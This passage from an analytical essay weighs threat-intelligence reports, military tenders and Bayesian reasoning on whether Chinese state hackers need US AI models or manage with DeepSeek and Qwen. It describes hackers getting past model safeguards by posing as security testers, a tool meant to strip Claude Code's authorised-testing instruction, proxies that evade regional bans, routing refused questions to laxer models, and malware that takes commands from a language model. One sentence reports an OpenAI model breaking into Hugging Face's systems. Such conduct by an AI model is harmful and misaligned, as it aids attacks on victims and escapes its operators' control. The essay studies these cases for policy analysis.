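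The hacker's reason for preferring DeepSeek is also less clear than Unit 42 suggests. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose the most permissive model because the US companies' controls hindered their work. OpenAI's account of refused requests supports this, but there is no similar evidence for Claude, because the surviving records don't show the hacker asking it for help with an attack. Unit 42 also says the light use of US tools is consistent with someone trying out what is on the market, and such a person might have stopped using Claude because of its price or the difficulty of accessing it from China.

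### What state-affiliated groups use

The owners of these servers may or may not have had anything to do with the Chinese government. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, says that it has scripts and logs from groups that do. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) presented its findings on 25 August, and NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* carried the same story. TeamT5 names three groups:

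- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws.
- Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.
- Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek.

According to TeamT5, Chinese hackers usually choose DeepSeek because it performs well, can be customised, costs little to run and has weak safeguards against hacking. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believes that hackers find it far too expensive. If TeamT5 is right, Chinese state groups pass over a better model from their own country to save money, which contradicts the assumption, shared by Penn and the people who think China is behind, that hackers pick the most capable model. Their choice between DeepSeek and Claude could also depend on price or safeguards, in which case it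 would be weak evidence of which is better.

The cost explanation is TeamT5's belief, and the firm admits that it cannot always identify the model used in an attack, so it may have missed some use of Kimi. But the evidence that the groups prefer DeepSeek comes from logs of its use, not from the absence of Kimi. The story gives only TeamT5's own description of its evidence.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, also said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that hackers need much more effort to get past their safeguards. These hackers apparently think US models are better, or at least want them, but use DeepSeek anyway. That is consistent with Chinese models being behind but still good enough for most hacking. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they adopted AI. The story gives no counts, and the groups may have had other reasons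 to attack more often. If AI was the main cause, a cheap Chinese model was enough to make a large difference.

Some Chinese hackers did get help from US models. TeamT5 says that the group Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to help it move between internal systems. The group got past the safeguards by posing as an engineer running security tests, much as GTG-1002 had done. The use of a cover story suggests that the group was using Claude itself, rather than another model inside Claude Code. The article calls Slime22 a group of Chinese hackers but does not say whether it works for the state.

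Another security firm, CyCraft, found a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots, some from as recently as February 2026. They showed the daily work of a company of about ten people that sells hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $44,500 to $74,000. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers obtained an employee's database from the messaging app Signal and asked ChatGPT to help them build a program to decrypt it. Bloomberg reviewed screenshots of this. The company sold to at least four hacking groups, and the activity of one overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. A state group can therefore benefit from a US model without having an account with any US company, if its supplier uses the model to write the tools. A supplier can also use a Chinese model, and the attack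 itself may not reveal which model was used.

### A Chinese model in Russian malware

State hackers outside China use Chinese models too. On 10 July 2025, two months before Anthropic noticed GTG-1002, Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) learned of emails to government bodies that carried a new kind of malware, which it named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) links the attack to APT28 "with a moderate level of confidence". SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, states in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) that Russian special services control the group.

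LAMEHUG gets its commands from a language model, whereas most malware arrives with them already written. It carries plain-language requests, one for commands that gather information about the computer and another for commands that copy the user's documents. It sends these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model for programming, runs whatever comes back, and then sends the collected files to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the hackers used a copy of the model that Hugging Face runs as a service, probably with stolen access codes, rather than downloading it. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, says it had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

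Google attributes the malware to APT28 without CERT-UA's qualification, and so does MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a reference catalogue of hacking methods. The entry treats the two names as the same malware. The link to a state is therefore firmer than in the cases from the open servers. The usefulness of the AI component is less certain. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that Google did not confirm that the model reliably produced working commands.

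A Russian state group chose a Chinese model when it could have used a US one, but hardly anyone would take this as proof that US models are behind. People reason this way about Chinese models when hackers use Claude. The Russian group's task was simple enough for a small model, and an open one on a public service was easy to reach. Other Russian spies later used Claude at every stage of an operation, so even one country's services have used both Chinese and US models.

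### The cases side by side

The state link in the table is the investigators' own judgement.

| Case | Who was behind it | Models and their roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io, July 2026 | Suspected China-linked operators; no group named | DeepSeek V4 Pro planned and decided; Claude Code carried out the steps | Break-ins at Thai and Afghan government systems and two Taiwanese companies |
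| Hunt.io, September 2026 | A Chinese-speaking operator; no state link claimed | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, interchangeable across all stages | Break-ins at a Beijing district government, an education AI platform and a university system |
| Unit 42, July 2026 | One person in Zhuhai; no state link claimed | DeepSeek ran attacks in Hermes Agent; Claude only tested; role of OpenAI's Codex unknown | AI-run attacks failed; manual ones succeeded |
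| TeamT5, August 2026: Grimfengxi, Teleboyi, Huapi | Groups affiliated with the Chinese state | DeepSeek (in Huapi's case probably) for attack code, scouting and an attack on email | More attacks overall; outcomes of single cases not given |
| TeamT5, August 2026: Slime22 | A Chinese group; state link not stated | Claude, in Claude Code, for moving through a network | Used after a break-in at a Taiwanese technology company |
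| CyCraft, August 2026 | A Chinese seller of hacking tools; one customer resembles a state-backed group | ChatGPT helped build a decryption program | Stolen Signal database; success of the decryption not stated |
| CERT-UA, July 2025: LAMEHUG | Russia's APT28 (moderate confidence) | Qwen2.5-Coder wrote commands for stealing files | Seen in live attacks on Ukraine; reliability unknown |

Anthropic's agent software appears in four of the seven rows, but only Slime22 clearly used Claude as its main help in an attack. In the first row the software was running DeepSeek, in the September case it could run either Claude or DeepSeek, and in Zhuhai it ran only tests. Chinese models did some of the work in five of the rows.

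The same mistake is possible with add-ons for Claude Code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers experimenting with one that contains more than 85,000 real cases of software flaws, collected by a former Chinese platform for reporting them. Such an add-on gives extra material to whichever model is connected to Claude Code, so finding it on a hacker's computer would not show that the hacker used Claude.

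Five rows out of seven can't be used to estimate how often Chinese hackers use Chinese models, because one of the five is Russian, two have no known state link, and TeamT5's row combines three groups. But the cases show that hackers with access to both US and Chinese models sometimes give the main job to a Chinese one, which would have been very hard to learn from company logs alone.

### Who leaves a server open

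Investigators find these servers because somebody made a mistake. In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent made it. The hacker asked over Telegram for a file server, and the agent started it in the main folder, which exposed everything from attack code to the logs of its own work. People who give an agent wide powers and don't check its work are probably more likely to be exposed this way, so the cases may overrepresent heavy users of AI as well as careless ones. A disciplined state group would rarely appear. Company logs also miss disciplined users, so combining the two kinds of evidence does not correct this bias.

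A model's name in a file can also mislead. It shows which service the hackers addressed, but a relay can pass the request to another model. Part of Nie's DeepSeek traffic went through a private relay, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude. Nothing in these cases suggests that the hackers' requests were redirected, but investigators could not rule it out from the files on the attacker's side.

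Reports often do not name the model that hackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2026 report describes suspected Chinese hackers who attacked a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with two agent frameworks. It names the frameworks but not the model. In a case involving criminal hackers, Google was highly confident that AI had helped write an attack program, mainly because the code was neat, full of explanations and included an invented severity score. Google thought the AI was not Gemini but could not identify it. It could, however, identify Gemini as the model that the Chinese group APT27 used to speed up work on a tool for managing a network that hides where attacks come from. The cases in which Google can identify the model are therefore likely to be skewed towards Gemini.

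The investigators also sell security products, and such companies gain when AI attacks look advanced. Hunt.io ends both of its reports by offering readers a product demonstration, and Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes. Unit 42 calls its case proof of a working autonomous capability, although none of the autonomous attacks succeeded. Hunt.io's July summary lists Taiwan among the countries where hackers exploited government systems, but the Taiwanese victims it describes are companies. These are reasons to discount their claims about how dangerous the attacks were. They have less reason to misstate whether the model was Chinese or American, and both Hunt.io reports include the server addresses and file fingerprints that Murray found missing from Anthropic's first report, so other investigators can check at least part of the work.

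## What the Chinese military and security services buy

The buyer in an official purchase is known, whereas it is often unclear whom the owner of an exposed server works for. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, posts tenders, or requests for bids, on a public website, and its tenders for AI software sometimes name the model. These tenders show which models a Chinese state body picks when it buys openly and under its own rules.

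### Models the military asks for

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry by late May 2025. Some references came from the same document, so the number of tenders is lower. The earliest dated from February 2025, a month after R1 made DeepSeek famous. The study found far fewer references to Qwen or to ChatGLM, Zhipu's earlier model family. In October 2025, Reuters reported (via The Jerusalem Post) that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens of documents in six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau concede that this is a small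 number for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

Much of the work is clerical. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an August 2025 tender from a unit that wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other tenders were for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". A March 2025 tender from a unit in Anhui province is the most relevant to the argument about hackers. The unit wanted a cyber range, a practice network on which soldiers train for attack and defence, that worked with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA was therefore looking for a Chinese model to help train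 its own hackers six months before Anthropic caught GTG-1002 using Claude.

Newer tenders name more developers. Two US House committees collected some of them for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the main ones. The oldest, from October 2024, was for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek, and in May it sought DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for developing software and AI agents. A July notice for handling medical records allowed either DeepSeek or Qwen. Like the operator Nie, these buyers seem to want several Chinese models they can switch between.

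CSET has the largest collections of procurement documents, but they contain the least information about individual models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers requests, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers contract award notices. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* gives further counts from the second study.

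| Study | Documents | Period | Findings on models or suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, with counts from Army Recognition | 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards | January 2023 to December 2024 | 1,560 winners, 338 of them more than once |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | January 2023 to December 2024 | Some requests for DeepSeek |
| Haver | PLA and defence-industry procurement records | Mostly late 2023 to May 2025 | Over 150 references to DeepSeek, with duplicates |
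| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred PLA tenders | Six months of 2025 | Dozens calling for DeepSeek |
| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | Mostly 2023 to 2025 | 12 tenders indicating DeepSeek, one mentioning Qwen |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | Three years to April 2026 | Requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others |
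| House committees, in Prokerala | Selected tenders | From October 2024 | GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax |

These counts can't be added up, because the researchers drew on the same public notices. For example, the House committees cite a tender of 10 July for a cyber range with DeepSeek that contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui tender, and it may well be for the same project. Nobody has explained why Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek in a sample that ends in December 2024, while Haver found none before February 2025.

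Haver did find one tender that may have called for a US product. In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilding corporation wanted a tool for preparing training text, with functions "based on an OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology, but it may only have wanted software that used OpenAI's request format, which also works with DeepSeek and many other models.

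### ChatBIT and other research with US models

US models appear much more often in military research than in tenders. The best-known example is ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports that six Chinese researchers described it in a June 2024 paper, and that two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They built it on Llama 13B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* repeats a claim that ChatBIT reached about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models.

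ChatBIT shows that PLA researchers found a US model useful in 2024. They had their own copy of the weights, though, so they did not depend on Meta's continued cooperation.

Other military researchers were considering US models at the time. Haver lists five PLA patent applications from June to December 2024 that involve language models in intelligence work. Three mention Llama, and another discusses using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help train a model. But a mention in an application is weak evidence of use. One application names more than ten models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released to the public.

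Chinese models have since replaced Llama as the base for military systems. DataExa, a contractor that lists several branches of the PLA as customers, said in October 2023 that the platform behind its "military large model" combined ChatGLM with two foreign models, Llama and BLOOM. In September 2024 it applied for a patent on a military model that started from Qwen. TRS, another contractor, built its intelligence model on DeepSeek and says it has sold the model to two PLA universities and several defence departments.

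Some researchers still used US models, but to produce training data for other systems, a practice called distillation. In July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 papers and patents on military distillation, most of them collected by Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, which Aaj TV carried as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one paper from 2025, members of PLA Unit 96941, which does intelligence and cyber warfare, used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training examples for a program that sorts social media posts.

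Neither case suggests that the researchers needed the best US models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest of the Claude 3 models that Anthropic released in 2024. Reuters doesn't say how many of the 80 documents involve a US model. Two of its examples are about shrinking image-recognition models to fit on drones and other military hardware, and Reuters mentions no US model in either.

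### Rules on secrecy and domestic sourcing

The PLA might buy Chinese models even if it thought US ones were much better, most obviously to protect secrets. Unit 96941's researchers wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. The May 2026 tender required all four model families to work on an internal network without internet access, which no closed US model can do.

China also has a policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic hardware and software, under its "information technology application innovation" (*xinchuang*) framework. The company 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, is part of this framework and advertises its domestically produced core components. McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the tenders they read require domestic technology. Some security officials also have political objections. Haver cites police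 university researchers who warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

The tenders show that military buyers expect Chinese models to be good enough for many official tasks, since they could have kept using people or older software. Neither the tenders nor the hackers' use of Claude shows how DeepSeek compares with Claude.

The PLA could use some US models and still keep its work secret. ChatBIT ran on Llama, and the PLA could install a newer US open-weight model on an isolated network in the same way. It may ask for Chinese models partly because they are the best it can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. Airbnb, a US company with no duty to buy Chinese models, told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models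 for customer support. Its choice suggests that there are reasons to use Qwen besides patriotism and sourcing rules, at least for routine work.

Chinese military experts are divided about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an army academy who consider R1 too large for small drones. The same specialists say that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. These doubts are about DeepSeek's fitness for combat and might also apply to a US model. Other Chinese researchers make flattering comparisons that are hard to believe. One paper puts DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

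### From tender to working system

A tender shows only what a buyer asked for, which may never have been delivered. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. They could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced. Reuters also could not establish whether all the products in its documents existed. It did find some that developers had announced, including a vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek and supports combat units at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and people who sell or develop such systems have a reason to exaggerate.

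There is less evidence about the police. Cheung and Lau describe trials in which officers use DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and analyse surveillance video, but they give no count of police tenders. They also say police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, which is plausible, but the book they cite came out in 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known. The US companies' reports show that some police and state security officials used Claude or ChatGPT for similar paperwork, so an office may officially buy one model while its staff use another.

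CSET's collections contain only unclassified documents, so their biggest omission is secret work. A hacking unit is unlikely to disclose the tools it plans to use. The House committees report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle cyber espionage and signals intelligence, visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. They don't say what the visitors discussed, and they identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

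The people who collect these documents also want to influence policy. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on chip exports, and the committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of US government contracts. Heavy PLA use of Chinese AI would strengthen both arguments, so the examples they chose may make adoption look more advanced than it is. But they would have had little reason to hide tenders for Claude or ChatGPT, because Congress would have been at least as alarmed if the Chinese military had openly sought US models.

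### How far the state depends on US models

The Chinese state as a whole does not appear to depend on access to US models. If Anthropic and OpenAI blocked every user in China, a DeepSeek or Qwen model on an isolated military network would still work. Some police offices, contractors and researchers would lose a tool they liked, but they could do most of the same translation, summarising and report-writing with a Chinese model.

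Hackers may be an exception, because their work is harder and hardly any of it appears in public tenders. A Chinese agency could use DeepSeek for office work and still want Claude for its most difficult break-ins. The tenders can't show whether any agency does this.

The state may also depend on US technology indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek trained its models on US-designed chips and reportedly on the outputs of US models. Losing access to either could delay better models, but the PLA could keep using the ones it already has.

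## Why a state hacker might choose a US model

In its tenders, the Chinese military asks for models that run on its own servers, and a Chinese hacking unit could use DeepSeek or Qwen the same way. A unit that takes the trouble to get Claude instead presumably has a reason. Most people assume it is Claude's greater ability, which is one of at least six reasons that would leave the same traces in Anthropic's logs.

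### Six explanations and their predictions

The explanations can be told apart only by what else one would expect to see.

| Why the hacker uses a US model | What one would expect if this were the main reason |
|---|---|
| Need: it can do things that Chinese models cannot | US models do the hardest steps; the operation fails or slows down after a ban; hackers try to get the newest version |
| Its agent framework is better | Claude Code or Codex on the hacker's computer, often with a Chinese model connected to it |
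| It costs the hacker less | Free, shared or stolen accounts; a switch to Chinese models when these run out |
| Habit | Routine tasks that most models can do; one model for everything; no sign of comparing models |
| It helps the hacker blend in | Requests hidden among those of ordinary customers; no effort to disguise the connection to the US service |
| The hacker uses several suppliers | Several models set up side by side; refused requests sent to another model |

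Several of these reasons may apply to the same hacker. Only the first means that the hacker relies on a US model, though the second could mean that the hacker relies on US software.

### What a US model costs a hacker

Claude and ChatGPT refuse many requests for help with attacks, so hackers have to work to deceive them, as GTG-1002 did. Another Chinese-speaking group tried to tamper with Claude Code itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article on research by the US security company CrowdStrike. Claude Code gives the model a standing instruction to take part only in authorised security testing, and the group used a program called ClawGod to try to remove that instruction.

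When hackers use a US model, the company's records of their prompts may include the names of targets and pieces of stolen data. The company can also close the hackers' accounts during an operation, alert the victims and publish the hackers' methods, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), so a hacker who uses DeepSeek runs less risk of publicity.

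China's Ministry of State Security, which itself conducts foreign espionage, has warned the public about further risks from the intermediaries who sell US models to Chinese users. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports the ministry's concerns that these sellers may use poor encryption, deliver a different model from the one they advertise, or keep users' data.

Penn thought that no competent state group would accept these drawbacks when a government could easily run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on a protected cluster of computers with an adapted version of Claude Code. But if a group did accept them, the same reasoning suggests that Claude gave it something Kimi could not. This is the best argument for treating GTG-1002's choice as evidence of a capability gap. One could reply that GTG-1002 may not have expected Anthropic to notice. This explanation is less plausible for the Chinese-speaking group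 that CrowdStrike described, which used Claude at some point between May and August 2026, long after Anthropic had publicised the GTG-1002 case.

How strong the argument is depends on how high the costs are. Let *U* be the value of the US model to the hacker, *C* the value of the best Chinese alternative, and *K* the extra cost of using the US model, including the risk of exposure. A hacker who weighs these things will choose the US model if

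*U* − *C* > *K*.

The choice therefore shows only that the US model's advantage is larger than *K*. That advantage must be large if *K* is high, but if *K* is close to zero, it can be slight and may be a matter of convenience rather than ability.

For many users, *K* does seem to be low. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. In a joint warning, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that get around regional bans, and systems that switch to another route when a US company blocks one. The warning is about Chinese AI developers, but hackers can use similar services. The Chinese-speaking group that CrowdStrike described reached Claude through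 a proxy service in China.

Refusals are not always a serious obstacle either. In one of the Chinese police and state security cases, Claude complied through many sessions and no safeguard intervened. State hackers probably have more to lose than police officers writing reports, since exposure can ruin months of work. But outsiders don't know how much these groups worry about exposure, so they can't infer from the hackers' choice how much better US models are.

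### Checking the explanations against the cases

If Chinese hackers needed US models, we would expect them to reserve those models for the hardest work. The best match is again the Chinese-speaking group CrowdStrike reported on, which broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. It relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, although it also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Chinese model, DeepSeek Chat. But Bot Mutiny does not say which model the group used for each step, and it does not connect the group to the Chinese state.

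The suspected Chinese operation that Hunt.io found in June 2026 suggests the opposite. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's model planned the work and decided what to do next, which demands the most of a model, while Claude Code ran the commands. However, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, the company, picked out customers who were using its models through frameworks such as Claude Code and secretly passed some of their requests to Claude Opus. The hackers were using DeepSeek this way, so Claude may have done some of the planning. But nothing shows that their requests were passed on, and Anthropic's figures for the practice come from July, a month after the hackers' logs.

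If Chinese state operators needed US models, we would also expect a ban to disrupt their work. No published case shows a Chinese state operation stopping because it lost a US model, and the smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. For hacking, the lack of such cases proves little, because a US company cannot see what hackers do once they leave its service. Anthropic, for example, does not say what GTG-1002 did after losing access to Claude. A quick return after a ban doesn't prove need either. The virologists' platform may have come back because its users needed Claude, or because new accounts cost so little that there was no reason to stay away.

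Hackers who need the best model would presumably try to get the newest one. A Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. A campaign from the same servers attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. By contrast, CrowdStrike's four groups almost always used older models. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, notes that legitimate users also do as much as they can with older models, because costs are rising. The four groups' choice suggests that existing models could easily handle most of their work. It doesn't rule out a gap between US and Chinese models, because an older Claude may still be better than the newest DeepSeek.

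The framework explanation fits the June operation well, since the hackers kept Anthropic's software and connected another company's model. It fits GTG-1002 less well, because that group used Anthropic's software and model together. Attackers can also work without Claude Code. Lee describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan that used a tool built from two open-source frameworks. In four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used.

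Chinese models are usually cheaper, so price can explain a hacker's use of Claude only when the hacker isn't paying full price. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang switched to running their attacks on AI access keys stolen from their victims, and used one key for about three weeks. An Iranian hacker spread work across free Claude accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single user. Chinese hackers could get free access in the same ways, though neither case involved them.

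A stolen key also provides cover, because the AI company's records point to the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report deliberately mixed their own requests with those of the owners. This explains why someone who already wants Claude would hide among its other users, but it is a poor reason to want Claude in the first place, since a downloaded model leaves no company records. The hacker in Zhuhai did the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and apparently wanted to hide from the US services. Unit 42 found that this person sent requests to Claude Code and Codex through a third-party relay, which made them harder to trace, but connected to DeepSeek and Qwen directly.

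Blending in could matter more for malware that contacts a model from inside a victim's network, where a connection to a well-known US service may look harmless. But a US service can also provide access to a Chinese model. LAMEHUG, the Russian malware found in Ukraine, contacted the US site Hugging Face to get commands from Alibaba's Qwen.

Habit is most plausible as an explanation for the police and state security offices, because their work was routine. Anthropic writes that one contractor's daily briefings did not display "any novel capabilities". Once a security bureau has written a manual and fitted its templates to Claude, switching means extra work even if a Chinese model would do just as well.

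Hackers around the world also seem to prefer closed models. Cisco's security research team, Talos, studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. They could have downloaded a Chinese model instead, so this is some evidence that closed models are better or easier to use. But the material included histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the coding program Cursor, so the sample would naturally contain many users of closed models.

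The attackers' own files best support the last explanation, that hackers use several suppliers. The operator Nie could switch among Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, the Zhuhai hacker had set up models from at least six developers, and the proxy used by the Chinese-speaking group that CrowdStrike studied could fall back on other AI tools. CrowdStrike found that the groups it studied used several models partly because the models' safeguards differ. The virologists' platform automatically sent biology questions that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model, and its developer wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Such a user appears in Anthropic's logs but may get the most sensitive help elsewhere.

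Using a foreign model does not necessarily mean that domestic ones are worse. Hugging Face first tried US models and then used Z.ai's Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an OpenAI model went out of control and broke into its systems (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

### How far one case should change a belief

The published facts do not show which of these explanations is right for GTG-1002, and the case should count as evidence of a gap only to the extent that a gap makes it more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, turns this into numbers:

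odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

In this example, the claim is that there is a large gap, meaning the best US models are much better at hacking than the best Chinese ones. The evidence is a published case of Chinese state hackers using a US model. Suppose the chance of seeing such a case is 0.9 if there is a large gap and 0.6 if there is not. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The second number is high because some Chinese hackers would still use US models out of habit, for convenience or for the other reasons, and US companies would still catch some of them.

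The evidence then favours a large gap by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which should raise anyone's estimate only a little. Someone who thought a large gap was 50% likely started at odds of 1 to 1 and should move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Someone who started at 20% should move to about 27%, and someone who started at 80% to about 86%.

People who find the case decisive in effect think 0.6 is too high. If Chinese hackers would hardly ever use a US model unless they needed it, the chance that they would use one without a large gap might be only 0.1. The ratio would then be 9 to 1, and a 50% belief in a large gap would rise to 90%. The best reason to reject such a low number is that Russian spies, Iranian security units and ordinary criminals also used Claude. Doubts about whether Chinese state hackers were behind the operation weaken the evidence further.

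Applying the same ratio again for every new case would also be a mistake, because the cases are not independent. Ten independent cases at 1.5 to 1 would multiply to about 58 to 1 and raise a 50% belief above 98%. But these cases come from the logs of the same few companies, and many of the users bought access on the same grey market. If the first case shows that Chinese hackers can easily get Claude and find it convenient, more cases are likely whether or not Chinese models are behind.

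A different kind of case could be much more informative. Suppose investigators found a Chinese state group that lost access to Claude, tried DeepSeek on the same target and gave up. One might put the chance of ever seeing this at 30% with a large gap and 5% without one. Such a case would be less likely to turn up whether or not the gap is large, but it would favour a large gap by 6 to 1 and raise a 50% belief in one to about 86%.

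### When a Chinese model is good enough

A hacker needs a model that can do the job, and a better one may add nothing. So if Chinese hackers stopped using US models, that would not show that China had caught up.

Suppose one kind of break-in requires a model that scores at least 50 on some scale of hacking ability. In the first year, the best US model scores 60 and the best Chinese model 40, so hackers need the US one. In the second year, the scores are 90 and 60. Both models are now good enough, and hackers who want to avoid refusals and bans switch to the Chinese one. They stop using US models even though the gap has grown from 20 points to 30.

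This seems to be roughly what happened with ordinary hacking. In the story carried by NDTV, TeamT5's chief analyst calls DeepSeek, the usual choice of Chinese hackers, "relatively powerful", and Bloomberg describes the models behind the state groups' attacks as basic tools. According to Meyers, the groups that CrowdStrike studied used no new methods of attack, but AI helped them exploit common weaknesses faster and in more places. Surveillance has a low threshold too. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that governments greatly expanded their monitoring without Anthropic's most powerful models.

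Some espionage needs no AI. Lee describes a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY, whose parent company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The group began operating in 2018 with a scanning system that people built without AI agents. In September 2024, it broke into US Department of Energy laboratories.

Other tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, have a much higher threshold, which can rise as defenders improve. A hacking group might therefore switch to DeepSeek for nine-tenths of its work but still rely on Claude for its most difficult targets.

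Reports of Chinese hackers using DeepSeek are therefore also weak evidence. If the chance of seeing such a report is 70% when there is a large gap between US and Chinese models and 80% when there is not, seeing one would lower a 60% belief in the gap only to about 57%.

Recorded use can also fall for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. If the checks work, its reports will describe fewer Chinese hackers.

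## Controlled comparisons of overall capability

Controlled tests measure ability more directly than hackers' choices do, because the tester gives every model the same tasks, tools and limits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models this way. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. The suspected Chinese operators whom Hunt.io found in June used this model to plan their attacks, so the result gives some idea of how much capability such hackers lose by using a Chinese model.

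### How CAISI turns test results into one score

A score of 70% on one test cannot be compared with 70% on another, because the tests may differ in difficulty. CAISI's solution is based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method for exams that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. AI models take the place of the students, and tasks take the place of the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has a single parameter for each task:

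*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*).

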